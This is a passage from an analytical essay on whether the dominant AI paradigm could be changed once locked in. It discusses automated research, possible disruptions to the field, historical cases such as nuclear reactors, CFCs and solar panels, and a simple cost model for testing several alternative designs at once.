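Automated research might end the last chance to change the choice of AI paradigm. If AI systems do most AI research, they will probably begin with directions that people have already written up, since Tang and Yang found that present systems' ideas stay close to the papers they start from. For this reason, a participant in the 2025 discussion defended work on alternatives that humans could not finish for decades. Even an incomplete research programme would give future AI researchers something to continue, and people would depend less on the AI's own judgement about what to pursue. The objection was that a half-formed idea is much less useful than an alternative that is almost ready. How much this matters depends on the time left. One participant more or less wrote off the next two years but thought it more likely than not that more than fifteen remained.

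A closed window can reopen. David regarded a history with one fork, after which nothing changes, as a simplification for teaching. Real technologies pass through a series of critical moments, and many of the disturbances that create them come from politics, culture or the physical environment. In AI the likeliest causes are these:

- Language models could stop improving with scale, which would give every company a reason to test alternatives.
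- Companies replace chips after several years, and each replacement is a chance to buy a different kind.
- AI systems that write code make it cheaper to rebuild software for a new design.
- A serious accident, or new laws on liability, could make the present design more expensive to use.
- Public opposition could change what companies are able to sell. Jedlička criticises forecasts of gradual human disempowerment for leaving this out, and points to Hollywood writers, who struck in 2023 partly to win rules on AI.

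Accidents are an unreliable way to change a technology, because they make people willing to change, but what people change to depends largely on work that others have already done. After Three Mile Island, American utilities stopped ordering reactors instead of turning to gas-cooled or heavy-water designs. No rival design was ready to build at full scale, and demand for electricity was growing more slowly. By contrast, when evidence against CFCs became strong in the 1980s, chemical companies already knew which substitutes to develop.

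### Backing one alternative or keeping several alive

Suppose there are five untried designs, and each has an independent one-in-five chance of being as good as B in the first example. The others never improve. Two adoptions are enough to find out which kind a design is, and they cost at most 4. Somebody who backs a single design succeeds 20 percent of the time. Testing all five at once costs at most 20, plus another 4 to finish launching a good one, and finds at least one good design 67 percent of the time, because

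1 − 0.8⁵ ≈ 0.67.

Testing the designs one after another would be cheaper if A gained no adopters in the meantime. But if ten people adopt A during each test, A's advantage will have grown from 2 to 6 by the start of the fifth, and a full launch would then cost 63 instead of 7.7. The case for testing several designs at the same time is stronger when the window is shorter.

The result changes if the tests are expensive. A budget of 10 split among the five designs gives each 2, which pays for one adoption, too little to show how good a design is. The American reactor programme of the 1950s and 1960s had a similar weakness, since most of the rival designs got only one demonstration station, which went badly. A small budget is better spent on proper tests of two designs than on token tests of five.

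Keeping a design on the market is difficult because, as Arthur argued about road and rail, increasing returns push the shares apart again as soon as the support is too small. Keeping the knowledge of the design alive is much cheaper. It requires a team, working code, and tests large enough to show how the design improves with scale. For an AI architecture that runs on existing chips, this might cost a small fraction of what a leading company spends on one model. For one that needs its own chips, even a fair test could cost more than most universities can afford.

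Support for a broad category of technology doesn't necessarily preserve the different designs within it either. When subsidies made the solar market grow quickly, makers of silicon panels could draw on established suppliers and expand. Makers of thin-film panels, which use far less material, depended on small partnerships and couldn't keep up. The policy helped solar power as a whole, but one design took most of the market. A general subsidy for safer AI would probably also favour whichever safer variant is easiest to build with today's chips and software. That might be the right outcome, but the government would not have compared that variant with the others.

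Countries can preserve a variety of technologies without coordinating. Jedlička expects AI to develop differently in the United States, the European Union and China because their laws and institutions differ. But this variety lasts only as long as each government is willing to pay more for its own design than the leading foreign one would cost, as the British and French reactor programmes showed.
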